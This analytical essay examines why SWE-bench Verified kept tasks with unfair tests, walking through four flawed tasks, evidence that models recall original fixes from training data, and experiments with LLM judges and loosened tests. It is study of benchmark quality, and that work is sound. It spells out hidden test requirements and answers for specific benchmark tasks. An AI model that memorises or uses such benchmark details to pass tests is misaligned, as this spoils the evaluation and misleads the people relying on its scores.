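| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not consistently solve | Serious flaw in the tests or the description | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | All 500 | Mismatch between issue and pull request | 68 | 13.6% |

Wang and colleagues also tested how much their 68 questionable tasks distort the leaderboard. Removing them raises the average score of the 131 systems by 2.77 percentage points and changes the rank of 84 systems, mostly by one or two places. Nine of the top ten positions change. A modest number of questionable tasks can therefore affect which system comes first, although strong and weak systems remain easy to tell apart.

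### What OpenAI has not published

In 2024 OpenAI released all of its reviewers' ratings along with the questionnaire. But for the 2026 audit, it named only three tasks with unfair tests, pylint-4551, sympy-18199 and django-14725, and published neither a list of the 138 tasks nor the engineers' verdicts. Its July 2026 follow-up, an audit of a later benchmark, refers to the work on SWE-bench Verified but doesn't add a list. To check their judges in November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu took examples of unfair tests from the 2024 ratings and from repairs to the later benchmark.

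The audit post also has no figures on how many of the six engineers typically found the same flaw, or how often the second team overruled a report. The level of agreement matters for any comparison with 2024, because three reviewers could easily have missed a typical flaw by chance if only one engineer in six noticed it. If five or six did, chance is a poor explanation, and something about the 2024 procedure or its reviewers must have been different. OpenAI gave some figures of this kind for the later benchmark, so it can collect them.

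OpenAI also did not report on a comparison group of tasks that o3 solved consistently, so readers cannot tell how often the same engineers would have found a serious flaw in a task that models solve easily. Reviewers who know that a capable model keeps failing a task have a reason to look for faults in the test, and they may judge a fair requirement unfair. OpenAI could have measured this effect by mixing in a few dozen solved tasks without telling the engineers which ones they were. The second team offers some protection against this bias, but only if its members did not also expect to find flaws.

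The lack of a list naming the 82 flawed tasks is the greatest obstacle to explaining why the 2024 reviewers missed the flaws. The three ratings for each task have been public since 2024, so anyone with the list could check how the reviewers rated those tasks. Many 0s would mean that the reviewers saw nothing wrong, and many 1s would mean that they noticed something but thought it minor. For now, anyone can check only the few flawed tasks that OpenAI or other researchers have named.

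## Four flawed tasks put through the 2024 questions

OpenAI named three tasks with unfair tests in its 2026 audit: pylint-4551, sympy-18199 and django-14725. Aggarwal and Hu describe a fourth, pylint-4661, though OpenAI has not said whether its engineers judged it too. All four are in SWE-bench Verified, so each passed a review by three people in 2024.

OpenAI released the reviewers' answers, but its 2026 post does not quote them for its three examples, and Aggarwal and Hu do not quote them for pylint-4661. The filter rule still implies that all twelve reviews of these four tasks rated both the issue text and the tests 0 or 1. A 1 for the tests means that some unusual solutions may fail.

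### pylint-4551: a function the issue never names

Pylint checks Python code for mistakes. It comes with pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are optional notes about what kind of value a variable holds. In the user's example, a class takes an argument written as `a: str = None`, and the user wanted the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`.

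The developer who fixed the GitHub issue *Use Python type hints for UML generation* moved the code for reading type hints into reusable functions in utils.py and wrote tests for them, according to the commit message shown below the issue. The test patch therefore imports `get_annotation`, `get_visibility` and `infer_node` from utils.py. None of these functions appears in the issue. `get_annotation` is new in this pull request, and `infer_node` probably is too, because the commit message also describes a new function in utils.py that replaces repeated code.

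Another developer could reasonably have the code in inspector.py, where the repeated code was, read the type hint and pass it to the part of pyreverse that draws the diagram. The diagram would then show the type, as the user asked. But when the grading program loads the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an ImportError. None of the tests in that file run, so even a test that checked only the finished diagram could not pass.

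In a later version of pylint's tests, Debian's *test_utils.py*, a test passes `get_annotation` a piece of parsed code and reads the `name` attribute of the result. If the original tests did the same, a developer would have had to guess what the function takes and returns, as well as its name.

The merged fix also differs slightly from the request. The user asked only for `a : String`, but a commenter pointed out that the type hint in the user's example was wrong, and the merged code marks an attribute as optional when its default value suggests it is. A model can't see the comment, and the 2024 reviewers had instructions not to read it. If the tests check for the optional marking, that is a second hidden requirement.

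The issue text is clear enough to deserve a 0 or 1. Question 2.1, on whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests, should have caught the flaw with a score of 2 or 3. A reviewer only had to look for the imported names in the issue text to see this. OpenAI's instructions include a warning about this flaw, and their first example is a new function from the gold patch. The form also showed the gold patch, which defines `get_annotation`, directly above the tests.

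### sympy-18199: one problem described, three tested

SymPy's `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. This is written xⁿ ≡ a (mod p), and p is called the modulus. A user reported that the function misses the root 0 when a is a multiple of p, and gave the example `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`.

Here a is 289, which is 17 × 17 and so leaves remainder 0 when divided by 17. The function should return every x from 0 to 16 for which x⁵ also leaves remainder 0. Only 0 works, because 17 is prime and divides x⁵ only if it divides x, but the function did not return 0. A developer can fix this by checking at the start whether a is a multiple of p and returning 0 if it is.

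According to OpenAI, the pull request closed three issues with `nthroot_mod`, but the task description contains only the last. In the pull request's summary, the function "now supports composite moduli", meaning moduli that are products of smaller numbers.

That is a different problem. To solve x³ ≡ 1 (mod 21), for example, we can solve it modulo 3 and modulo 7, since 21 = 3 × 7, and then combine the answers. Only x = 1 works modulo 3, while 1, 2 and 4 work modulo 7. The numbers below 21 that satisfy both conditions are 1, 4 and 16. The check for multiples of p doesn't help here, because 1 isn't a multiple of 21. A developer would have to write code that factors the modulus, solves each part and combines the results, none of which is requested in the issue.

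The tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

I doubt that a careful developer would have handled composite moduli anyway, although fair tests may include inputs closely related to the reported one.

The issue uses p, the usual letter for a prime, for the modulus, and its example uses 17. SymPy's *Release Notes for 1.6* (2020) list a separate change that made `nthroot_mod` incompatible with composite moduli. The finished version supports them, so that restriction probably came first, and a developer working on the earlier code would have found composite moduli ruled out on purpose. The same notes list a later fix for prime powers, such as 9 or 125, by the contributor who wrote the gold patch and had added support for composite moduli, so even that contributor apparently did not get the general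 case right the first time.

OpenAI does not explain why two of the three issues were left out of the task. The pull request lists all three on separate lines, each starting with "Fixes". A script that stored only one issue number per keyword would keep the last, which is the one in the task, but this explanation is a guess.

The issue text is clear and deserves a 0, but the tests should have received a 3 on question 2.1, the rating for tests that are too broad. A reviewer could also have reported the two missing issues under question 3.3, which asks for any other major reason not to use the task. The first clue was in the pull request, which reviewers opened before answering any questions. To confirm the flaw, though, a reviewer had to decide which issue each assertion (an individual check in a test) belonged to. All three issues concern the same function, so an unfair assertion may differ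 from a fair one only in its numbers. A reviewer can easily see that 21 is not prime, but might not notice that 1,333 is 31 × 43, or realize that it matters.

### django-14725: one name among several

A Django model formset is a set of forms on one web page, each tied to a database record. It can also include blank forms for creating new records. The task comes from a request for a way to let people edit existing records without creating new ones. *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation* (Rav, 2016) explains that developers were setting the number of blank forms to zero, but visitors could still create records by submitting data for extra forms that weren't on the page.

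The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which OpenAI says the description does not explicitly require. This wording is weaker than for `get_annotation`, which OpenAI says the description does not mention at all. The description may therefore hint at the idea of `edit_only` without specifying the name.

Rav proposed a different name, `can_create`. It would default to true, and a developer would set it to false to block new records. The name fits Django's conventions, because formsets already had options called `can_delete` and `can_order`. A solution that used it could block new records correctly and still fail, because Python raises an error when a test passes `edit_only` to a function that has no such parameter.

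The implementation was also still open. Rav's method worked for ordinary formsets, but he wrote that model formsets also needed a check on the records' primary keys. He asked the other developers for ideas. *GSoC Task 6* (2019), a contributor's account of later work on the same feature, did use the name `edit_only`. That version put the parameter in the `BaseModelFormSet` class and skipped the step that saves new objects.

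Django eventually set `edit_only` only in `modelformset_factory`, a function that builds these formsets. In July 2022 a user reported in Django's *New FormSet.edit_only only set when formset created by modelformset_factory* (2022) that formsets built any other way crashed when saved. The gold patch was one of several possible designs, and another, a default value on the class, might have prevented this bug.

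A reviewer might fairly have given the issue text a 1, since the desired behaviour is clear and only the interface is missing. The answer to question 2.1 should again have been a 2 or a 3. To reach it, the reviewer had to notice that `edit_only` was a new name, and then ask whether a competent developer might have picked another. The second step is easy to skip because a test can't switch on a new option without using its name, so `edit_only` can look like an unavoidable part of the test. Using the name in the test would have been harmless if the description had specified it.

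### pylint-4661: the issue names one directory and the tests another

Pylint used to keep data between runs in `~/.pylint.d`, a hidden folder in the user's home directory. A user requested that it follow the XDG specification, a convention for where programs store their files. Aggarwal and Hu report that the issue gives the location as `~/.local/share/` followed by the program's name. But the test requires the path to equal `appdirs.user_cache_dir("pylint")`, which on Linux is normally `~/.cache/pylint`.

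A developer who uses the directory named in the issue therefore fails. None of the 30 leading submissions that Aggarwal and Hu examined solved the task, and all 30 patches they regraded passed once they loosened the test. The tests here contradict the issue, so a developer has to ignore part of the request to pass, whereas the tests in the other three tasks require something that the issue leaves out.

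Question 2.1 covers all reasonable solutions, and putting the files where the issue says they should go is plainly reasonable. The maintainers' choice was defensible too, because XDG has a separate directory for cached files, which a program can recreate if they are lost, and pylint's stored data arguably belongs there. A developer who knows the convention well might have made the same choice despite the user's request.

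The issue text looks clear, so a reviewer could have given it a 0. The tests should have received a 3, the score for tests that "look for something different than what the issue is about". OpenAI's warning covered details that differ from the issue as well as details missing from it. But the required path does not appear in the test, so a reviewer had to know, or look up, which directory `user_cache_dir` returns and compare it with the one in the issue. Someone who recognized appdirs as a library for finding the proper directories could easily have assumed that the test was checking for XDG compliance.

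### How visible the flaws were

| Task | Clue in the tests | Closest example in the 2024 warning | What the reviewer had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| pylint-4551 | `get_annotation` in an import line | New function | Search the issue for the name |
| django-14725 | `edit_only` as a parameter | New variable name | Search for the name, then consider whether others would do |
| pylint-4661 | A call to `user_cache_dir` | None, but the warning covers details that differ from the issue | Find out which directory the call returns |
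| sympy-18199 | Calls with composite moduli | None | Match each assertion to the issue |

The flaw in pylint-4551 was by far the easiest to find, because it takes only a text search and no knowledge of pylint. A reviewer would most likely miss it by skipping the import lines, which programmers often treat as setup for the real tests, or by seeing the function's name and assuming that any sensible solution would include such a function. OpenAI accepts that some models might think of creating one, but points out that a correct fix doesn't need it.

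A text search would not have revealed the flaw in sympy-18199, because the tests call the same function that the issue names. The reviewer needed some number theory to spot it, and OpenAI had not required its reviewers to know SymPy beforehand. The examples in the warning (a function, a variable name and an error message) are all signs of narrow tests, so a reviewer who used them as a checklist would have found nothing wrong. Difficulty therefore plausibly explains why the flaw in sympy-18199 was missed, but it does not explain the miss in pylint-4551 well.

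These four tasks are not a representative sample. OpenAI chose its three to illustrate the problem, so they are probably clearer examples than most of the 82 it found. Two of the four come from pylint, which supplies only 10 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged five of those 10, compared with 46 of Django's 231, though 10 tasks are too few to conclude much about pylint.

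### How memory can hide a flaw

A model that saw the original fix during training may know a detail that the issue leaves out. It can then pass an unfair test, which makes the task appear to work. The presence of test material in training data is called contamination. OpenAI warned about it when it released SWE-bench Verified, because the tasks came from public code that large models had likely read.

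In its written reasoning on django-14725, for example, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and concluded that the code it was working on might predate it. It decided to add the parameter, noting that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI says the model correctly identified version 4.1, which makes the model sound more certain than it was. But to pass the test, the model needed the parameter's name, not the version.

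OpenAI describes this as part of its first evidence of contamination, along with the 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. It does not say how many of the 31 the model solved from memory. Aggarwal and Hu list three ways an AI system can pass a test that demands an unstated detail: guess the detail, infer it from the repository, or recall it from training. For django-14725, the model could easily have inferred the wrong detail from the repository, because the existing options point towards `can_create`. It may have guessed correctly, but its reasoning makes recall the best explanation. OpenAI published no such reasoning for the other tasks, and some of them may have been easier than OpenAI thought.

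To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns in which to vary its questions. Another model rated how much task-specific information the answers contained, and a further check removed cases in which GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models reproduced parts of the original fix or the task description for some tasks. Gemini, for example, returned the changed line of code for a Django task when given only the task's number. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered. Persistent questioning may also extract more than a model uses when it is trying to fix a bug.

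A model can pass a narrow test with only a partial memory of the fix. In django-11451, the fix stops Django from searching its database when someone tries to log in without a username or password. GPT-5.2 recalled the new condition word for word but put it too early, before Django has looked for a username supplied under a custom field name, so its patch would reject users who log in that way. OpenAI nevertheless says that the model produced "the exact gold patch". A capable model can work out where a line belongs by reading the code, but it can't work out an arbitrary name that the issue leaves out. A partial memory of the fix may supply that name.

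*SaltBench* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 15 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found signs that it remembered some of the original fixes. The model solved 13 of the tasks under both set-ups. Six of those solutions closely resembled the original fixes. The study treated this as inconclusive, and a short fix may have only one natural form. The stronger evidence came from two tasks in which the model wrote lines of the original fix before it had read anything that could have shown them, but still failed.

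A model's memory probably hides some flaws better than others. It can supply a detail missing from the issue, as it did with `edit_only`. The pylint-4661 issue, however, names a directory, and a model that follows the issue will use that directory even if it has read about the cache directory. This may be why no leading submission solved the task, although pylint's code is as public as Django's.

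A high pass rate is weak evidence that a test is fair. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks that almost every leading submission solves. These tasks require details such as an exact error message or a particular list order. AI systems may tend to make the expected choices, but they may also have remembered the required details. The submissions' patches differed from one another, so it is unlikely that they all copied the original fix, but they could still have shared one remembered detail.

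Memory may also have kept some flawed tasks out of the 2026 audit, if o3 reliably recalled the details their tests required. That could have made the 2024 reviewers' mistakes harder to discover, but it cannot explain their ratings, which did not depend on models' results.

Aggarwal and Hu suggest an experiment to separate recall from inference. Researchers would ask models released at different times for the missing details, first with only the issue and then with the repository as well. A model that needs the repository is probably inferring the detail, while one that manages without it is guessing or remembering. If memory is the reason, an older model whose training data predates the fix should do worse. The date of a fix can mislead, though, because its details may already be public. Django 4.1 came out in 2022, but *GSoC Task 6* had put the name `edit_only` on the public web three years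 earlier.

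## Whether a reviewer could see the flaw without a competing solution

OpenAI has offered one explanation for why the 2024 reviewers missed these flaws. On the Latent Space podcast in February 2026, the host suggested that OpenAI could have caught the unfair tests the first time. Olivia Watkins of OpenAI replied that it is much harder to find a problem in the abstract than when you have "a very smart agent's best effort solution" to compare against.

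### What a competing solution adds

A competing solution gives the reviewer a specific failure to explain. In django-11790, Django's login form had lost the HTML attribute that limits the length of a username, and the task is to restore it. The test checks that the form stores the limit as the number 255. A reviewer who reads that line sees the correct limit and will probably accept it. But Aggarwal and Hu describe a failed patch that stores the limit as the text '255', as Django's own code does in another class, and produces an identical web page. Anyone who sees this patch fail will realize that the test distinguishes a number from text, a difference that doesn't affect users of the form.

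OpenAI's audit post contains a similar clue for pylint-4551, the log of a failed run in which Python could not import `get_annotation`. An engineer with this log does not have to search the issue for every name in the tests, because the log shows which one caused the failure. A competing solution would probably help even more with sympy-18199. A patch that fixes only the described bug fails on the assertions for the other two bugs, so the engineer doesn't have to work out which assertion belongs to which issue.

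The 2024 OpenAI form showed reviewers only the maintainers' solution. They had to imagine any other solutions, and the review included no step for writing or running one.

OpenAI could hardly have given the reviewers strong AI-written solutions at the time, since a failed patch from GPT-4o was usually a bad patch. But developers could have written them. By the reviewers' time estimates, one fresh attempt at each of the 500 selected tasks would have taken at most about 480 hours, excluding the three longest tasks and the time needed to learn each codebase. That is about a fifth of the estimated 2,265 hours the whole screening took. A developer who had never seen the pull request for django-14725 might well have named the new parameter `can_create`, which would have failed the test.

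The evidence for Watkins's explanation is thin. She only believed that the 2026 engineers could see the models' solutions, and the audit post doesn't mention it. The audit also used at least twice as many reviewers per task as in 2024, so even if the engineers could see the solutions, it can't show how much of the difference in findings was due to them. When OpenAI audited a later benchmark in July 2026, its reviewers had to reach a first judgment from the task description, the tests and the gold patch before they could look at a model's attempt.

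### Whether the pull request made the maintainers' choices look obvious

Reviewers may also have missed the flaw because they had already seen the solution. This is an inference from the order of the form's steps, and OpenAI has not suggested it. Reviewers opened the pull request before they rated the issue text, so a reviewer of django-14725 could know that the maintainers had named the new parameter `edit_only`. The name may then have seemed to follow from the user's request.

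In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use two ideas from psychology to explain flaws in benchmarks, including those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Solution fixation is the tendency to get stuck on a design one has already seen, and the curse of knowledge is the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when judging what others could know. They argue that people who create a benchmark become anchored to their own solutions and assume that their unstated choices are obvious.

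One of their examples comes from BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks. The reference solution for one task leaves out two samples, which the instructions never say to do. Domain experts re-reviewed the task without noting this, while all five language models that Tu and colleagues used as auditors reported it. Tu and colleagues suggest that the solution's author knew a good scientific reason for omitting them. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and it applies more to a solution's author than to a reviewer who read the solution a few minutes earlier.

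*Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) offers some indirect support. In its experiment, programmers rated how easy three pieces of code were to understand. Next to the code, the researchers displayed a made-up score, presented as a validated measure. One group saw a 4 and the other an 8, and the number significantly influenced the participants' own ratings. So irrelevant information can affect how programmers judge code. But a pull request is relevant information, and the 2024 reviewers were judging whether tests were fair, not how easy code was to understand.

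Showing reviewers the pull request can also help them, because a reviewer who sees only the issue and the tests can't always tell whether a function already exists in the project. The gold patch shows which names are new, and OpenAI had told reviewers to look for new names. So although the patch can make a narrow test look reasonable, it can also help reviewers recognize one.

Reviewers rejected the tests of about 61% of the tasks, so the order of the form did not prevent them from finding unfair tests. But because everyone followed the same order, the published ratings can't show whether reviewers would have found more flaws if they had opened the pull request last. OpenAI could have checked by giving half the reviewers the issue and the tests before the pull request.

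The two explanations could both be true, since seeing a different solution is one way to break a fixation on the first. But they suggest different remedies. If Watkins is right, reviewers needed to see another solution, but if the pull request misled them, hiding it until they had rated the issue might have been enough.

### Automated reviewers with and without attempts

Watkins's claim is easier to test on language models than on people, because researchers can run the same model twice on the same task, once with a competing solution and once without. Tu and colleagues did this with ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. They knew of 12 defects in it, which they had found by auditing the tasks and the benchmark's creators had confirmed. Each model first looked for defects using the instructions, the reference solution and the grading script, then tried again with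 a program that an AI agent had written for the task.

| Model | Defects found without the agent's program | Defects found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Four of the five models found more defects with the agent's program, and none found fewer. The strongest model found only one more, partly because it had already found ten by reading. On BIXBench, Gemini 3.0 Flash found 16 of the 24 known issues, up from 11, but Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found fewer than before. The BIXBench auditors saw only short summaries of the agent's work, which Tu and colleagues think were less informative than full programs.

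More direct evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified itself. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 look for flaws in 168 benchmarks. In one mode it read only the files that define a task, and in the other it also read records of AI agents' attempts at the task and their test results. Across eight benchmarks, reading the records led it to report major flaws in a further 8.5% of tasks. On average, it had rated only 53% of the major flaws it found with the records as major when it read the task files alone.

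On SWE-bench Verified, the model flagged 57 of the 500 tasks from the task files alone, 21 of them for major flaws. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues don't say how many it flagged when it also had the agents' records, but they recalculated the leaderboard without those tasks. The leading system's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, and the new scores taken together are consistent only with about 100 flagged tasks. So seeing the agents' attempts seems to have nearly doubled the number of tasks the model flagged. Most of the major flaws were probably real, since the researchers checked 25 of them by hand and agreed with 23.

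The same model also found major flaws in pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, two of OpenAI's three examples, without access to OpenAI's post, the pull requests or the web. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues do not say whether the model needed to see an agent's attempt to find them.

These results support Watkins, since a competing solution helps most language models find flaws, and the gain on SWE-bench Verified looks large. But better readers need that help less, as with Opus 4.6 on ScienceAgentBench.

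### Judges that read only the issue and the tests

Aggarwal and Hu gave their two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, less information than the 2024 reviewers had. Each judge received the issue text, the test patch and a list of the FAIL_TO_PASS tests, but not the gold patch, the repository or any attempted solution.

The prompt has the judge assess fairness in steps. The judge first identifies the problem or missing feature the issue describes, then lists everything the tests require, including every function they call and every value, order and message they check. It marks each requirement as settled by the issue, settled by convention or existing code, or open, and must quote the issue for any requirement it marks as settled there. For each open requirement, it must describe a reasonable fix that would violate it or explain why there isn't one. In pylint-4551, for instance, the list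 should include the name `get_annotation`. The issue has no text to quote for that name, and a fix written entirely in inspector.py would violate the requirement.

The judge gives a score from 1 to 4 only after this. A 1 or 2 means every reasonable correct fix passes. A 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid results, such as an exact message. A 4 means the tests check how the developer wrote the fix, for example by calling a private function or a new one that the issue never mentions. If the judge can describe a reasonable fix that fails, it must give at least a 3. Aggarwal and Hu count a task as flagged only if both judges give it a 3 or 4.

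The judges therefore use competing solutions, but they invent them in a sentence or two instead of being given them. The 2024 form also asked reviewers to consider other solutions, but reviewers could answer with a rating and a short explanation without describing any.

To measure accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu collected 344 tasks for which they already had good evidence about the tests. They used 138 of them to develop the prompt, then froze it and scored the other 206 once.

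| Evidence about the tests | Tasks scored | Flagged by both judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair: all three 2024 reviewers said they might reject valid fixes | 67 | 65 (97%) |
| Unfair: other researchers later repaired them for being too narrow (SWE-bench Pro) | 45 | 35 (78%) |
| Fair: all three 2024 reviewers approved them, and at least 90% of leading systems pass with differing patches | 94 | 4 (4%) |

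Overall, the judges detected 100 of the 112 unfair tasks (89%) and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Claude alone did just as well. GPT alone detected 94% of the unfair tasks but wrongly flagged 18% of the fair ones, so requiring both judges to agree mainly removed GPT's false alarms.

All three human reviewers had already found the problem in each of those 67 tasks by reading, so the 97% doesn't show that the models can detect flaws that people missed in 2024. The reviewers' published ratings could also have been in the models' training data, which would make this part of the test easier.

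The better test is SWE-bench Verified, where three reviewers had accepted every task. The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%, scoring 78 of them 3 and 39 of them 4. They could not have produced these flags by remembering the old ratings, because the reviewers had rated these tests acceptable. If the error rates from the validation tasks applied here, about 16 of the 117 flags would be wrong and the judges would have missed about 12 flawed tasks. The real error rates are probably higher, because Aggarwal and Hu validated the judges on clear cases. The two judges agreed on 91% of the validation tasks but only 83% of SWE-bench Verified.

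The flags also match the results of AI systems that the judges knew nothing about. The 30 leading submissions solve an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap remains above 50 percentage points among tasks with similar time estimates.

Aggarwal and Hu had left out the gold patch partly because they feared it would anchor the judges, but they also tested showing it. On the 138 development tasks, the judges detected 65 of the 75 unfair tasks and wrongly flagged three fair ones with the patch, compared with 61 and two without it. Adding the patch changed the verdict on five tasks, while rerunning the same prompt changed it on six, so the patch's effect was too small to measure. The judges did agree with each other more often when they had the patch.

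Detection did not fall when the judges saw the original fix, as it should have if seeing the fix made unfair tests look fair. This is only weak evidence that the pull request didn't mislead the 2024 reviewers. The judges got everything at once, with detailed instructions to look for alternatives, whereas the human reviewers opened the pull request first and may have spent some time with it. The judges also never saw the pull request discussion, where maintainers may have given good reasons for their choices.

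The detailed steps made little difference on the SWE-bench tasks. The judges detected 39 of the 45 unfair SWE-bench tasks in the development set with those steps, and 38 with a one-paragraph prompt that only asks whether the tests would reject a different correct fix. The shorter prompt reduced detection more on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which have longer descriptions. If people resemble models in this respect, a more detailed form might not have helped the 2024 reviewers with obvious flaws.

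### Running the rejected solutions

Aggarwal and Hu tested a judge's claim that some correct fix would fail by looking for such fixes among the patches from the 30 leading submissions. They took patches that failed at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test but no PASS_TO_PASS test, so that nothing else in the project was known to be broken. They found 2,186 such patches in 108 of the 117 flagged tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 then edited each task's tests to remove only the requirements that the issue leaves open. It saw the judges' findings and the gold patch but none of the failed patches, and it could decline if it thought the tests were fair. The edited tests had to meet three conditions:

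- At least one FAIL_TO_PASS test still failed on the unrepaired code.
- The gold patch still passed every test.
- Patches that had passed the original tests still passed.

Claude produced valid new tests for 93 of the tasks and declined the other 15. Of the 2,186 patches that had failed, 1,331 (61%) passed the new tests. At least one of these patches passed in 86 of the 93 tasks.

Looser tests let more patches through even if the original tests were fair, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. They first told Claude to loosen one requirement anyway, then used a second prompt that let it decide whether the tests needed any change. The second prompt included none of the judges' findings, so they also ran it on the flagged tasks for comparison.

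| Tasks | What Claude was told | Tasks with loosened tests | Failed patches that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Given the judges' findings, may decline | 93 | 61% of 2,186 |
| 108 flagged | No findings, may decline | 82 | 49% of 2,186 |
| 79 unflagged | Must loosen one requirement | 76 | 29% of 417 |
| 79 unflagged | No findings, may decline | 0 | None of 417 |

The 29% is the most useful comparison because it shows how often failed patches can pass a looser test even when the original was probably sound. Five tasks account for 96 of the 120 patches that passed. Aggarwal and Hu read some of these patches and found that, in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. In the other 74 tasks, only 8% of the failed patches passed.

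The zero in the last row is weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5.5, which left these tests unchanged, was also one of the two judges that had rated them fair, so the two results are not fully independent.

A patch that passes a loosened test may still be wrong. The new test for pylint-4661 accepts almost any absolute path containing "pylint", including /tmp/pylint, which the issue gives no reason to use. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their estimate of the effect on scores as an upper limit. If every patch that passed were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45.

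Some individual cases are convincing, though. In django-12308, a user reported that Django's admin site displays read-only JSON fields in Python's format, and suggested calling an existing method, `prepare_value`, to fix it. The test also requires a particular display for a value that can't be stored as JSON. A patch that does exactly what the user suggested raises an error on that value and fails. Aggarwal and Hu reran 20 failed patches after Claude removed this check, and all 20 passed. A reviewer in 2024 could have found this flaw by trying the fix proposed in the issue.

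### From models in 2026 to people in 2024

The judges' results show that the text of many tasks contains enough evidence to detect an unfair test, but not that a person could have been expected to detect it. A 2026 model can check every assertion in a long test file without getting bored, and it was probably trained on a great deal of Django and SymPy code. Aggarwal and Hu paid about 3.5 cents per judgment, while a human review took an estimated 27 minutes, often in a project the reviewer didn't know.

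The models may also have memorized the original fixes, so they may have had more information than the issue and the tests. This probably made little difference, since giving them the gold patch hardly changed their verdicts.

The best evidence that people can see such flaws without a competing solution is that the 2024 reviewers found hundreds of unfair tests just by reading. But the flaws left in SWE-bench Verified are the ones that three reviewers each missed. These are likely to be harder to see than the ones they caught, so a competing solution would have helped most with them.

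Reviewers would have had less need for a competing solution on some of the 39 tasks that the judges scored 4. That score covers tests that depend on a new name that isn't in the issue, as in pylint-4551, and a reviewer could find a flaw like that without seeing anyone else's code.

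## How three reviews and a four-point scale let flawed tasks through

A reviewer in 2024 could notice an unstated detail in a test and still pass the task, because reviewers had to rate how much harm the detail did. A 2 or 3 from any one reviewer removed the task, but a 1 did not.

### The line between a 1 and a 2

OpenAI told reviewers to give tests a 1 if they cover "the majority of correct solutions" but may miss some unusual ones, and a 2 if they may miss "some perfectly reasonable solutions". These definitions overlap. Suppose seven in ten developers would write a fix that passes, and the other three would write an equally good fix that fails. The tests fit a 1 because they cover the majority of correct solutions, but they also fit a 2 because they miss some perfectly reasonable ones. OpenAI gave one example task for each rating, which doesn't help much with cases in between.

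A reviewer who was sure of the definitions still had to predict what other developers would write. In django-11790, the test accepts the maximum length of a username only as the number 255, although the text '255' produces the same web page. Two careful reviewers could both notice this and score the tests differently. One might think that storing a length as text would be odd and give the tests a 1, which would not remove the task. The other might know that Django itself stores such a limit as text in a different class and give them a 2, which would.

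All three reviewers gave this test a 0 or a 1. Yet Aggarwal and Hu found that 23 of the 30 leading AI submissions failed only the tests for the fix itself, and 22 of those passed once the test checked the finished page instead. The supposedly unusual solution was therefore the most common one, at least among AI systems, many of which run on the same few models.

The lower end of the scale is also a problem, because a 0 means that the tests "perfectly cover all possible solutions", and few tests can do that. A strict reviewer might therefore give nearly every task a 1, which makes a 1 a weak sign of trouble. Under OpenAI's rule, a task with three 1s stayed in, even if all three reviewers doubted the same line of the test.

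Reviewers may also have misunderstood the word "cover". To programmers, test coverage usually means how much of the code the tests exercise. In that sense, tests that check three bugs cover more than tests that check one, so a wide test looks like a good one. The form should have prevented this reading, because the question was whether all reasonable solutions would pass. But *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, which reuses the 2024 ratings, calls this rating "test coverage" and explains that poor coverage may let incorrect solutions pass, which is the opposite of rejecting correct ones. Nobody has shown that the 2024 reviewers misread the scale, but OpenAI published their written explanations, so someone could check.

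Oliva and colleagues acknowledge that a 1 and a 2 can be hard to tell apart. Their summary of the scale slightly raises the threshold for a 2, because they describe it as tests that overlook "several" reasonable solutions, where OpenAI wrote "some". A reviewer who followed their wording could give a 1 to a test that rejects a single reasonable alternative.

### Whether the 2026 engineers used a stricter standard

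Aggarwal and Hu's scale leaves less room for judgment, since one reasonable fix that fails is enough to flag a task. By that rule, their judges flagged four tasks that nearly every leading system solves and whose tests all three reviewers had accepted in 2024. A 1 is a defensible rating for such tests on OpenAI's scale, so the reviewers may have seen the unstated detail and judged it correctly by the rules they had.

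*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* shows how much the standard for judging tests can matter. In one experiment, a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged the tests of 165 tasks on which the 2024 reviewers had been unanimous. The reviewers had rejected the tests in 56 of these tasks and accepted them in 109. On its own, the model caught about 4 of the 56 and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 109, as estimated from the published scores. When it judged the same tasks with access to lessons drawn from the reviewers' earlier verdicts, such as a warning against tests that reject reasonable alternatives, it caught about 52 and wrongly flagged about 23.

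The model reviewed the same tests with and without the lessons. In one case, without the lessons, it identified that the test required the exact warning from the original fix, but cited the match as a sign that the test was good when it was evidence of a flaw. People can presumably make the same mistake, although OpenAI's reviewers also received lessons through feedback on practice tasks.

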